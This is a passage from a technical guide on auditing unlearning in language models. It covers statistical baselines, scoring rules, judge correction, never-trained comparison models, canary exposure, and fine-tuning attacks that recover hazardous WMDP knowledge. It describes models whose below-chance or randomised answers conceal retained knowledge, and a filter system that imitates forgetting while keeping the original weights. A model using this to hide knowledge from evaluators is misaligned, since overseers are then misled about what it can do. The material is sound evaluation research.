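O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 a robust version of the test. However, 25% is still too low a baseline for these. The model that scored 54.7% without seeing the questions got 696 right, including the 405, so it got 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 33.5%. The same subtraction gives 28.7% and 26.8% for the other two models (own calculation). A question stayed in the test if even one of the three models missed it, which leaves many of the cues that only one or two models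 could use.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, and two of them scored 34.7% and 33.9% on the robust questions. Both scores are above the 27.5% threshold, so the binomial test would reject the null hypothesis that the models were guessing at the chance level of 25%. But one of the models that saw only the answer options did about as well. The test can't show whether the filtered models drew on the same cues in the options, general biology that the filter kept, or hazardous text that it missed.

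General knowledge raises c even on a test with well-matched options. Deeb and Roger point out that anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago. A model that can rule out one of four options has a 33% chance of guessing the answer. If it can do this on 30% of the questions, its expected score is 27.5%, which is above the threshold for 1,273 questions even though it knows none of the answers (own calculation).

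The chance level can also change during an attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned one filtered and one unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice texts, after removing any that matched their list of hazardous terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions. Even training filtered models on deliberately false biology often raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false texts made the models better at exploiting cues in the test. If so, an options-only score measured before an attack is not a safe baseline for a score measured after it.

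After the attack, the auditor can compare the same model's answers when it sees the full question and when it sees only the answer options. Suppose it gets 200 items right only with the question and 150 only without it (invented numbers). If the question made no difference, each of these 350 items would be equally likely to be in either group. The exact binomial test with n = 350 and c = 0.5 gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the question helped. A high p-value would be less informative, because a model that knows virology may recognise the one true statement among four without the question, and the options-only score can then include the knowledge the auditor is looking for. Using a never-trained model as the baseline avoids this problem.

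### Scores below chance

A one-sided test ignores scores below chance, even though a model can consistently do worse than guessing only if something in it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. One unlearning method that Deeb and Roger tested trains the model on every incorrect answer to each question. Enough of this training could push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing while leaving the facts easy to recover, because the correct option would be the one the model rates least probable.

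Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect feigned memory loss. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes tests in which a suspect who claims to remember nothing of a crime must choose between a true detail and a plausible false one. Someone with genuine amnesia should be right about half the time. Someone who is pretending usually picks wrong answers on purpose and scores significantly lower, most likely because they know the right ones. On 50 such questions, 18 or fewer correct answers would be below chance at the one-sided 5% level (own calculation).

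Someone who scores at chance may still be feigning. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that a substantial proportion of people who feign deliberately randomise their answers, and the test fails to detect them. They asked 73 people to feign colour blindness and examined whether patterns in the order of the answers would reveal the randomising. Similarly, if an unlearning method drives a model towards equal probabilities for all four letters, the test can miss knowledge the model still has.

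Another memory test, the Test of Memory Malingering, bases its cut-off on how patients with real brain disorders score rather than on chance. People see 50 drawings and then pick each one out of a pair. As *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* explains, these patients do quite well, so a score below 45 suggests feigning, even though guessing would yield only about 25. Similarly, an audit of an unlearned model can base its threshold on the scores of a model that was never trained on the removed material.

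For an audit, a two-sided test splits the 5% significance level between low and high scores. With 157 questions, it rejects the null at 28 or fewer correct answers (17.8%) and at 51 or more (32.5%). With 1,273 questions, the limits are 287 (22.5%) and 350 (27.5%). The two-sided test requires a higher score to show ordinary recovery, which reduces its power. With 157 questions, the power to detect a true accuracy of 30% is 28%, compared with 40% for a one-sided test (own calculation).

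A score below chance needs the same checks as one above it. A model that always picks a letter that is seldom correct will score below 25%, and a model without the knowledge may too if the wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Missing answers can also push the score below 25%, as in the 14.6% that Doshi and Cooper Stickland measured for an RMU model, but an unanswered question is not evidence that the model avoided the correct answer. The test is therefore valid only when the model has to choose one of the four letters.

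A model's avoidance of correct answers is also less useful to an attacker on four-choice questions than on two-choice questions. If the model is right 10% of the time on four-choice questions, an attacker who rejects its answer and picks randomly from the other three will be right 30% of the time. If the model is always wrong, the attacker will be right 33% of the time, compared with 100% for reversing its answers to two-choice questions.

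### Letters, text and generated answers

The same model can pass or fail depending on how the auditor extracts its answers. Feng and colleagues set out two formulas for a question q with options a₁ to a₄. Letter scoring shows the model the question and all the options, a prompt called P, and takes the most probable letter:

answer = the letter L in {A, B, C, D} with the highest Pr(L | P)

Text scoring compares the probabilities of the options' wording, corrected for length:

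answer = the option a with the highest (1/|a|) × log Pr(a | q)

where |a| is the number of tokens in a. A third approach lets the model write freely and checks whether the answer appears.

Feng and colleagues found that the optimised-prefix attack on WMDP-Bio reached 53.9% accuracy when they scored the model's most probable letter, but 26.3% when they scored the text it generated. The 25% guessing rate for choosing among letters need not apply to written answers, so the 26.3% should instead be compared with the model's score on written answers without the prefix. Feng and colleagues report little improvement over that score. The prefix seems mainly to have helped the model choose letters, perhaps partly because the prefix itself contained some of the answers.

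After fine-tuning attacks, unlearned models similarly tended to regain the original model's accuracy under letter scoring but not under text scoring, where recovery was particularly limited after unlearning with NPO. Feng and colleagues also searched for short additions to the prompt that would produce the correct answer. When the model only had to rank the correct letter above the other three, neither RMU nor NPO reduced the success rate much. When the letter had to be the most probable of all tokens, both reduced it sharply. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU lowered the success rate but NPO raised it above the original model's. The experiment used the first 100 questions of each subject, so small differences could be noise, but the reversal for NPO shows that the scoring rule can change which method looks better.

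O'Brien and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between defences. They made a 1,076-question version of WMDP-Bio that calculates each answer's probability separately, so the model never sees the options together. The filtered models scored well above 25% on the multiple-choice version but at about chance on this one. A method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text did better than filtering on multiple choice, but worse on the separate-answer version.

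A model may also choose the correct letter without giving reasoning that supports it. In a small 2026 project on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, the experimenter removed a direction from the models' activations and then read a sample of the answers that had become correct. The reasoning supported the answer in 40% of the sampled cases for one model and 47% for another. In the rest, it contradicted the chosen option or did not support it.

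Those percentages should also be compared with a baseline. Among answers that were correct both before and after the attack, 63% and 60% had supporting reasoning, so much of the incoherence was already there. Lucky guesses account for some of the rest. The first model scored 53.9% after the attack. If it had the knowledge to answer some questions and guessed on the rest with 25% accuracy, about 29% of its correct answers would be luck (own calculation). The samples were small, so the gap between 40% and 63% may be partly noise. The result is a good reason to read generated answers, but it does not show that more than half of the recovery was false.

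The auditor should choose a scoring rule that fits what the audit is meant to establish, and should do so before seeing the results, as with the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test. If the audit tests the information null, any score above a correctly calculated chance level counts against it. If the concern is that someone will obtain usable instructions, scoring written answers measures the harm more directly.

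### Open-ended answers

Written answers have no built-in guessing rate, which can help because a low chance level makes a small amount of knowledge easier to detect. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained models on invented facts and tested each fact by whether the correct answer appeared in 50 generated tokens, by a choice among 100 options, and by the probability of the correct answer. With 100 options, the guessing rate is 1%, and 4 correct answers out of 100 are enough to reject chance, compared with 33 out of 100 when there are four options. A model that recalls 5% of the facts and picks at random on the rest would pass the first threshold about 85% of the time and the second about 20% (own calculation).

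For free text, the auditor has to measure the rate of accidental matches, because some answers, such as a common literary genre, are easy to guess. The auditor can measure this rate by testing a never-trained model or by comparing each generated answer with the correct answer to a different question of the same type. Suppose a never-trained model produces 2 matches in 400 questions. The unlearned model would then need at least 9 matches for a one-sided p-value below 5% under Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts without assuming a known chance level.

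Written answers can also understate how much knowledge a model stores. Wu and colleagues trained a model to memorise 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who is whose mother, with a meaningless token in place of the relation. It then answered only 36% of ordinary-language questions about these facts correctly. After they fine-tuned it on 50 of the facts for each relation, using one ordinary phrasing, it answered 76% correctly on the remaining facts. The missing answers had been in the weights, but most phrasings did not retrieve them.

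### When a judge marks the answers

Exact matching misses correct answers in other words, so auditors often ask a second language model to act as judge. The judge makes its own errors. Let TPR be the probability that it flags an answer that does contain the forgotten fact, and FPR the probability that it flags one that does not. If the true rate of revealing answers is r, the judge will flag

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r

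of them on average. Even when r is zero, the flagged share is FPR, so the false positive rate acts as the chance level. With an FPR of 4%, a judge would report about 40 recovered facts in 1,000 answers from a model that revealed none.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this into a test that puts the burden on the developer. The null is that the true rate is at least some limit m. People check a small set of answers to estimate TPR and FPR, and the judge marks a much larger set. With t = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × m, the model passes at the 5% level only if the flagged share is below

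t − 1.645 × √( t(1 − t)/n + m² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − m)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of human-checked answers with and without the fact. The last two terms under the root allow for uncertainty about the judge.

In an invented example, m is 5%, TPR is 90% and FPR is 4%, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 human-checked answers of each kind. Then t is 8.3%, and the model passes if the judge flags less than 4.9%. Treating the judge's error rates as exactly known would have raised the limit to 6.9% and let too many bad models through. Even a model that reveals nothing would be only slightly below the 4.9% limit, because the judge would flag about 4% of its answers. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of FPR. With 1,000 human-checked answers without the fact instead of 100, the limit would be 6.6%, making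 it much easier for a clean model to pass. *Noisy but Valid* shows that if the judge is poor enough, the auditor does better to discard it and test on the human-checked answers alone.

The correction works only if the judge errs at the same rates on both sets. Unlearned models often produce repetitive or contradictory text, and a judge that is reliable on fluent answers may not be on these. The human-checked answers should therefore come from the unlearned model after the attack, not from the original model.

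## Building and checking the never-trained comparison

Testing a never-trained model gives the chance level, which is hard to calculate because letter preferences, answer cues and general knowledge all affect scores. To build this model, a developer repeats the training that gave the original model its knowledge, with the same starting weights, procedure and settings, but leaves out the forget set.

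For the unlearning benchmark *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) built pairs of original and never-trained models in this way from language models with seven billion parameters. One pair used BBC news articles and the other used material on Harry Potter. On questions about the news articles in the forget set, the original model scored 63.9 and the never-trained model 33.1, on a scale from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the correct answer. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to expect a score near zero from a model without the knowledge. Two unlearning methods did reduce the score to zero, but they also reduced it to zero on the articles the model was supposed to retain.

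Even with the same settings, researchers must choose whether to match the number of passes through the data or the number of training steps. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned their original models on 1,000 records and their never-trained models on 800 of them. Six passes took 186 steps for the original models and 150 for the never-trained models. With 186 steps, the never-trained models would have trained on each record about 7.4 times instead of six (own calculation). Either way, the models differ in more than the missing records, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* showed that a sensitive test can detect a difference in training steps alone.

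### How many never-trained models an audit needs

Suppose a never-trained model scores 33% and the unlearned model 38% after the same attack. If scores vary by several points from one training run to the next, this gap is weak evidence of remaining knowledge. The auditor needs several never-trained models, each trained with a different random seed, to measure this variation.

The simplest test ranks the unlearned model among K never-trained ones. If the null hypothesis is true and the unlearned model behaves like another draw from the same group, its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places. The p-value is

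p = (1 + number of never-trained models that score at least as high) ÷ (K + 1)

When the unlearned model's score is ranked against the scores of K never-trained models, the one-sided p-value can't be smaller than 1/(K + 1). With three never-trained models, it is at least 0.25, however large the gap in scores. To reach 5%, a one-sided test needs at least 19 never-trained models, and with exactly 19 the unlearned model must outscore all of them. A two-sided test needs at least 39 to reach the same level.

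An auditor can manage with fewer by assuming that the scores of never-trained models follow a normal distribution. If K of them have mean m and standard deviation s, the unlearned model's score is significant at the one-sided 5% level when it exceeds

m + t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

where t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Three models that score 30%, 33% and 36% give a threshold of 43.1%. Nineteen models with the same mean and spread would lower it to 38.3% (own calculation with invented scores). Three scores are too few to check the normal assumption, and the threshold depends heavily on it.

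Fewer runs are enough when the claim concerns an unlearning method rather than one model. Suppose a researcher separately trains and unlearns three models, and also trains three "never-trained" models without the target data. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six were unlearned, so if all three unlearned models outscore all three others, the p-value is 1/20, or 5%.

### Testing the test on a model that never saw the records

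A never-trained model can also reveal a faulty measurement, and Gulati and Wunder use it mainly for this. Their audit relies on membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. For each record z, they calculate

membership score = L(θ; z) ÷ L(θ₀; z)

where θ is the model under test, θ₀ is the starting model before fine-tuning, and L is the average loss per token, which is low when a model finds the text predictable. Dividing by the starting model's loss allows for some texts being easier to predict than others.

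The AUC compares scores on the forget set with scores on records that were not used in fine-tuning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen record from one group scores higher than one from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means that the score cannot separate the groups, while 0 or 1 means complete separation. Researchers often take an AUC near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. This assumes that a model never trained on the forget set would also have an AUC of 0.5, so Gulati and Wunder test that assumption first. They use the metric to judge an unlearning method only if never-trained models have an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55.

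They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two collections of text, with three seeds for each combination. The never-trained models had these average AUCs:

| Collection | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA (scientific abstracts) | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | 0.122 | 0.257 |

On BookMIA, an auditor who expected 0.5 would have concluded that both models still bore traces of records they had never been fine-tuned on.

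The likely cause was the choice of comparison records. Both collections label each text by whether it was probably in the starting model's original training data. Gulati and Wunder drew the forget and retain sets from the texts labelled as probably included and the comparison records from the rest, so the two groups of books differed in more than whether they were used in fine-tuning. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison records with unused ones from the same pool as the forget set, the AUC for Qwen rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

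They made this repair after seeing the failure, and only for Qwen, so it supports their explanation but doesn't show that BookMIA always has this problem. Text length could also matter, because every BookMIA excerpt reached the 512-token limit, while only a handful of the 1,300 ArxivMIA texts scored for each seed did.

Checking the starting models would not have exposed the fault, because before any fine-tuning the AUC was about 0.460 on BookMIA and 0.463 on ArxivMIA. The separation appeared only after training on the retained books, presumably because that training also made other excerpts from the same pool easier to predict.

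Gulati and Wunder call the range from 0.45 to 0.55 an engineering tolerance, not a test of equivalence. To pass the two one-sided tests described earlier, a result's 90% confidence interval would have to lie entirely within that range. Llama on ArxivMIA would pass, with an interval of 0.469 to 0.479, but Qwen on ArxivMIA (0.427 to 0.519) and the repaired comparison (0.481 to 0.565) would not. These intervals are our own calculation from the reported standard deviations across three seeds.

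### Changes that are not deletion

A rise in a model's loss on the forget set does not have to come from unlearning. To see how much of it arises without any deletion, Gulati and Wunder express each change as a fraction of what retraining achieves:

shift = [L(changed model) − L(original model)] ÷ [L(never-trained model) − L(original model)]

with all losses measured on the forget set. A shift of 0 means no change and 1 matches retraining. Their controls gave these averages:

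| Change | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Train again on the same data with another seed | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Update the original model with 200 new records | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Retrain without the forget set | 1 | 1 |
| Retrain without the forget set, then update | 0.911 | 0.947 |

A routine update produced 13% of the full shift on ArxivMIA without any deletion request. It also shifted the never-trained model, so if a company updates its model between unlearning and the audit, the never-trained model needs the same update.

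Gulati and Wunder then apply all their criteria to each unlearned model. Its AUC must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Its shift on the forget set must be at least 0.5, while the loss on retained records may move by at most 0.2 on the same scale. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, may rise by no more than 10% on retained and held-out text. A setting passes only if, for each of the three seeds, the same model meets every criterion in a run without numerical failure.

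On ArxivMIA with Llama, retraining passed for every seed, but none of the tested settings of three approximate methods did. The joint verdict was necessary because an auditor who looked only at the AUC would have mistaken some badly damaged models for successful deletion. When gradient ascent was combined with training on retained data, four of the seven settings had an average AUC within the range but multiplied perplexity on the retained records by between 12.7 and 49 million.

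Averaging across seeds could also have misled the auditor. Another setting met the shift and perplexity limits on average, but only one of its three models met both limits, and none met the AUC criterion.

The membership criterion is strict for a single run. With 200 forget-set records and 300 comparison records, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.026 when the true value is 0.5. A perfect deletion would have about a 6% chance of missing the range in one run, and about a 16% chance of missing it at least once in three independent runs (own calculation). That error rate is too low to explain why every method failed, especially as many settings failed on perplexity by a wide margin. The results cover only two small models, light fine-tuning and the settings that Gulati and Wunder tried.

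### Privacy leakage as a ratio

Lee and colleagues bring the never-trained model into the score itself. Their privacy-leakage measure is

PrivLeak = [AUC(unlearned) − AUC(never-trained)] ÷ AUC(never-trained)

Each AUC compares the forget set with held-out texts, using a membership score based on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A large negative value means the forget set still looks like training data. A large positive value means unlearning went too far and made the forget set look less like training data than text the model had never seen. Lee and colleagues count values between −5% and 5% as success.

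On the news articles, the never-trained model's AUC was 0.47, so this range corresponds to AUCs from about 0.447 to 0.494. An unlearned model with an AUC of exactly 0.5 would have a leakage of 6.4% (own calculation) and fail. This fits the aim of matching a never-trained model rather than random guessing. But Lee and colleagues used a single never-trained model for each collection, and another seed might have given 0.49 instead of 0.47. They report confidence intervals for their other scores but not for this one. *EvoMU* (2026), which uses the same measure, warns that the underlying membership score can depend on how the data are split and vary greatly between random samples.

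Dividing by the never-trained AUC also makes results hard to compare between collections. A rise of 0.1 counts as 20% if the never-trained model has an AUC of 0.5, but as 82% if its AUC is 0.122, as found on BookMIA (own calculation). Reporting both AUCs would avoid this.

Privacy leakage can disagree sharply with a test of knowledge. After gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, the model scored 31.0 on questions about the forgotten news articles, close to the never-trained model's 33.1. But its privacy leakage was 108%, which implies an AUC of about 0.98. The model had lost the answers, or at least no longer gave them, but its outputs on the articles made it easy to tell which ones it had unlearned.

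Agreement with a never-trained model can mislead too. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes a system in which the original model drafts each answer and a filter rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. The system came close to a never-trained model on the paper's measures of forgetting and leakage. But it still contains the original model with all its knowledge, and anyone with access to the weights could remove the filter.

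### Testing each record separately

An AUC pools all the records, so opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose unlearning leaves half of the forget set with scores two standard deviations above their scores in never-trained models, and the other half two below. The AUC would be exactly 0.5. Someone who knew the usual score of each record and the direction of its error could still classify 84% of the cases correctly (own calculation, assuming normal scores with equal spread).

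Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built a test for individual records. They train many models and collect two sets of scores for each record, one from models that learned and then unlearned it, and one from models that never trained on it. The score is x = log(q ÷ (1 − q)), where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. After fitting a normal distribution to each set, they calculate

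likelihood ratio = N(x; μ_U, σ_U²) ÷ N(x; μ_N, σ_N²)

for the model under audit, with U for unlearned and N for never-trained. In an invented example, both distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5, with means of 2.0 for U and 1.0 for N. A model with a score of 1.9 gives a ratio of about 5, so the score is about five times as likely if the model once trained on the record.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers and created 10,240 unlearned versions of them, enough to compare 128 models that had unlearned each record with 128 that were never trained on it. For the two strongest unlearning methods, a pooled attack recognised forgotten images with less than 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Separate tests for each record had an advantage over guessing two to three times larger. Both attacks ranked the methods similarly, so a pooled test, which takes less compute, may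 be good enough for choosing between methods, but it underestimates how much information remains.

Results varied widely between images, and every unlearning method made some of the forgotten images easier to recognise. The result for a single image also depended on the order of the training data. Hayes and colleagues unlearned one image in 100 models that differed only in that order, and the test failed to recognise it in ten. An average would hide both the images that became easier to recognise and the variation between runs.

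The same approach worked on a language model, PaLM 2, after fine-tuning on 300 handcrafted examples. Hayes and colleagues trained 20 models with these examples and 20 without, which would also have been enough models for the rank test. The attack stayed at least 80% accurate except on random strings of characters. One unlearning method hid these strings best after two passes. Further passes made them recognisable again, because the model then assigned them abnormally low probabilities.

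An unlearned model may differ from a never-trained one because of the unlearning procedure rather than any memory of the record. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two possibilities. Its efficacy test compares a model that unlearned a record with a never-trained model that went through no unlearning. In its privacy test, both models went through unlearning, but only one had trained on the record.

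For a method that deletes small weights and then retrains, the efficacy test was right 81.1% of the time and the privacy test only 54.4%. The unlearned model was easy to tell from a never-trained one, but mostly because of side effects that would also appear on a record outside the training data. An auditor of knowledge recovery can control for these by also applying the unlearning method to the never-trained models, using other records as the ones to forget. Otherwise, the rank test may reject the null because of damage from unlearning.

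Naderloui and colleagues also found that the choice of records affects the result. After unlearning with SCRUB, their privacy test had an AUC of 52% on randomly chosen images. On images that the original model had strongly memorised, unlearned together with less memorised ones, the AUC reached 73.5%. They needed 90 extra models for their image tests and doubt that the approach is practical for large language models.

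### Substitutes when retraining costs too much

When the knowledge comes from a large model's original training, an auditor usually needs a substitute for retraining, and each substitute depends on an assumption.

The never-trained comparison takes the least effort to build with invented facts, such as those about the fictional authors in TOFU. To apply the results to real knowledge, an auditor must assume that unlearning works equally well on facts learned in a short fine-tuning run and on facts that appeared many times in the original training data. The auditor cannot test that assumption with invented facts.

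A model released before the facts existed can also be the baseline. Lee and colleagues started from Llama 2, which predates their news articles. This approach assumes that nobody could have inferred the answers from earlier information. One of their questions is what share of Israel's arms imports came from the United States between 2019 and 2023, and a model that knew earlier figures might make a good guess. If the audited model is newer and more capable than the baseline, it may guess better, which would look like remaining knowledge.

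Pretraining on filtered data requires the filter to catch every source of the knowledge. For Harry Potter, Lee and colleagues started with a model that had not been trained on the books. They then trained it on fan wiki articles, whose content they wanted the unlearned model to retain. It scored 28.9 on questions about the books, compared with 59.4 for the original model. Some of that score may come from facts that appear in both the wiki and the books. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues serve as the never-trained comparison for hazardous biology.

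An auditor can avoid needing a second model by comparing the unlearned model's scores on the forget set with its scores on similar records unused in training. The two groups must be interchangeable apart from their use in training, which a developer can ensure by randomly dividing one pool before training begins. The auditor can then shuffle the labels "forget" and "unused" many times. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the real one, that produce a score gap at least as large as the observed gap. The auditor has to shuffle related records, such as excerpts from one book, as a group. BookMIA illustrates the problems that can arise when the two groups come from different pools.

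### Ranking a planted secret

Before training a model, a developer can draw a secret at random from a set of equally likely alternatives and add it to the training data. Later, an auditor ranks the true secret and every alternative by the probability the model assigns to each. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced this method to measure what neural networks memorise by accident.

In an invented example, the secret is a four-digit code in the sentence "The access code is 4821", chosen from 10,000 possibilities. If the unlearned model has no information about the code, the true one is equally likely to take any place from 1 to 10,000. This gives an exact p-value:

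p = rank ÷ number of alternatives

The calculation needs no never-trained model and no assumption about the shape of a distribution. Because the developer chose the code at random, the test is unbiased even if the model strongly favors codes such as 1234. If the code ranks 300th after unlearning, the p-value is 0.03. If it ranks fourth after an attack that did not use the code, the p-value is 0.0004.

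Researchers usually report the rank as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of alternatives) − log₂(rank)

The exposure is 5.1 bits at rank 300 and 11.3 bits at rank 4, out of a maximum of 13.3. The p-value equals 2 to the power of minus the exposure, so each additional bit halves it. The maximum depends on the number of alternatives, so exposures from different tests are hard to compare without knowing the maximum for each.

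A secret can have high exposure without the model revealing it. At rank 4, for example, three wrong codes are more probable than the right one. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in fine-tuning data, notes that even the top-ranked code may not appear when the model writes its most probable text. It therefore measures recovery from generated answers separately. The ranking can detect slight traces that do not appear in generated answers.

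*A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains that without memorisation, a secret's rank is on average about half the number of alternatives, which corresponds to an exposure of about 1. The average exposure over many secrets is higher, about 1.44, because a few secrets rank near the top by chance. With 20 independently drawn secrets, the average must exceed about 2.0 bits to be significant at the 5% level (own calculation using Fisher's method for combining p-values). An auditor who took any average above 1 as evidence of memorisation would often report it in a model that had none.

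When there are too many alternatives to score, the auditor can draw 999 at random and rank the true secret among the resulting 1,000. The p-value is again exact, but it cannot fall below 0.001. With 19 random alternatives, the minimum is 0.05, for the same reason as with 19 never-trained models.

A very low rank can also be informative. If unlearning pushes the true code to place 9,990 out of 10,000, only ten codes are less probable, and the two-sided p-value is 0.0022. Someone who suspected this could search the bottom of the list.

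The exact test works only for secrets planted before training. It doesn't work for facts about real viruses, because nobody drew those facts at random from a set of equally likely alternatives. A developer can use planted secrets to check whether an unlearning method removes them, but must assume the result carries over to biology.

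## Telling relearning from fresh learning in fine-tuning attacks

Fine-tuning attacks need a further comparison because fine-tuning can teach a model the answers. If the score rises, the model may have regained knowledge that was still in its weights (relearning) or acquired new knowledge during the attack (fresh learning). Only relearning counts against the unlearning method. Fresh learning can occur even when the attack text leaves out the answers, because the model may infer them from the text or get practice with the test format.

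### Excess recovery and the difference of the gains

An auditor can measure fresh learning by giving a never-trained model the same attack, with the same text, settings and number of steps. The part of the unlearned model's score that fresh learning does not explain is

excess recovery = U₁ − N₁

where U₁ and N₁ are the scores of the unlearned and never-trained models after the attack. An alternative is to compare how much each model gained:

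difference of the gains = (U₁ − U₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

where U₀ and N₀ are the scores before the attack. Rearranging gives

difference of the gains = excess recovery − (U₀ − N₀)

so the two measures agree only if both models start from the same score. These invented learning curves show how far apart they can be.

| Fine-tuning steps | Never-trained model | Damaged model with nothing left | Model with suppressed knowledge | Model that forgot little |
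|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| 20 | 29% | 24% | 40% | 46% |
| 50 | 32% | 31% | 55% | 46% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% | 60% | 47% |
| Excess recovery at 100 steps | | 0 | 27 | 14 |
| Difference of the gains at 100 steps | | 15 | 42 | −6 |

The damaged model starts at 10% because it often gives no valid answer. Fine-tuning repairs this, and the model ends level with the never-trained one. Its excess recovery is zero, but the difference of the gains is 15 points, which comes entirely from the repair. After 20 steps the two measures have opposite signs, with excess recovery at −5 points and the difference of the gains at +10.

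The model that forgot little has the reverse problem. Its knowledge was never hidden, so the attack adds almost nothing and the difference of the gains is negative. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a case by adding random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions was 58.3% before the noise, 56.2% after it and 53.5% after fine-tuning on retained data. An auditor looking only for a rise would have found none, although the model still answered most of the questions correctly.

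Excess recovery is therefore the better measure of whether knowledge remains. It can be too low if the auditor stops the attack before fine-tuning has repaired the damage, so the auditor should keep fine-tuning until both curves level off.

Chen and colleagues also attacked a never-trained model on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Their score, extraction strength, is the largest share of an answer's ending that the model can complete word for word when given everything before it. A score of 0.4 means the model needs the first 60% of the answer. The attack trained the model on the forget and retain sets together, so some fresh learning was certain.

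| Learning rate | Never-trained | RMU | NPO | Excess recovery, RMU | Excess recovery, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | | |
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | −0.015 | 0.042 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.393 | 0.069 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.508 | 0.156 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.223 | 0.135 |
| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

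We calculated the last two columns ourselves. The never-trained model's score more than doubled at a learning rate of 0.00005, which accounts for some of the rise in the other models' scores. RMU started 0.025 below the never-trained model and NPO started 0.025 above it, so the difference of the gains is always 0.025 higher than the excess recovery for RMU and 0.025 lower for NPO. At the highest learning rate, both unlearned models scored 0.134 after fine-tuning and had the same excess recovery, but the difference of the gains would be 0.050 for RMU and zero for NPO.

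RMU's score of 0.611 is far above anything the never-trained model reached, so the choice of measure matters little there, but it does matter for gaps of a few hundredths. Gaps that small may also be noise, because Chen and colleagues used one random seed throughout.

### Relearning time and the anamnesis index

Earlier studies by Golatkar and colleagues in 2020 and Tarun and colleagues in 2023 measured relearning time instead of a final score. Relearning time is the number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain its accuracy on the forgotten data. The idea is that a model that still holds the knowledge should regain its accuracy quickly.

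Deeb and Roger object that relearning time alone has no reliable baseline. If a model regains the knowledge in 40 steps, the knowledge may have been hidden in the weights, or it may be easy to learn from nothing. Chundawat and colleagues had proposed a ratio that supplies the missing comparison, the anamnesis index:

anamnesis index = T_U ÷ T_N

T_U and T_N are the numbers of steps the unlearned and never-trained models need to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy. In a hypothetical case where the unlearned model needs 40 steps and the never-trained model needs 200, the index is 0.2, which suggests that knowledge remained. A value near 1 means the unlearned model learns about as fast as one that never had the knowledge.

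The index works only if the never-trained model eventually reaches the target. In the invented curves above, that model levels off at 33%, so it has no relearning time for a target of 55%. This will usually happen when the attack text leaves out the answers, which is also when recovery is most convincing. Excess recovery is still defined in that case.

Relearning speed also depends on things other than stored knowledge. Feng and colleagues unlearned one model on multiple-choice questions and another on full documents, then fine-tuned each on both formats. Relearning tended to take fewer samples when the attack text had the same format as the unlearning text. Developers can train models to make later fine-tuning slow. A long relearning time may therefore mean only that the attacker used the wrong format or too few steps.

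### Scoring facts that the attacker never saw

The anamnesis index needs a never-trained model, which rarely exists for knowledge from a large model's original training. Deeb and Roger's alternative is to choose the attack text so that fresh learning should be impossible. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose facts that the original model knows and that nobody could guess from one another or from the rest of the training data.
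2. Divide them at random into a training part T and a held-out part V.
3. Unlearn both parts.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Score it on V.

Unlearning often hides both parts in the same way, so training the model to answer questions about T can undo the hiding for V as well. Because the training text says nothing about V, the auditor can train on hundreds of facts without teaching the answers. Deeb and Roger define the quantity that a good unlearning method should minimise as

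recoverable accuracy = max over attacks of E[accuracy on V after an attack that uses T]

where E is the average over random divisions. The maximum matters because one failed attack does not rule out a better one.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts. In each run, the attacker trained the model on 628 questions and the auditor scored its answers to 157.

| Facts | Where the model learned them | How Deeb and Roger limited overlap |
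|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Original training | One year does not reveal another |
| MMLU, a general exam | Original training | T and V come from different subject groups |
| WMDP on biology and cybersecurity | Original training | Filtering cut 3,260 questions to 785 |
| Random names and birth years | Added fine-tuning | A random generator chose each year |

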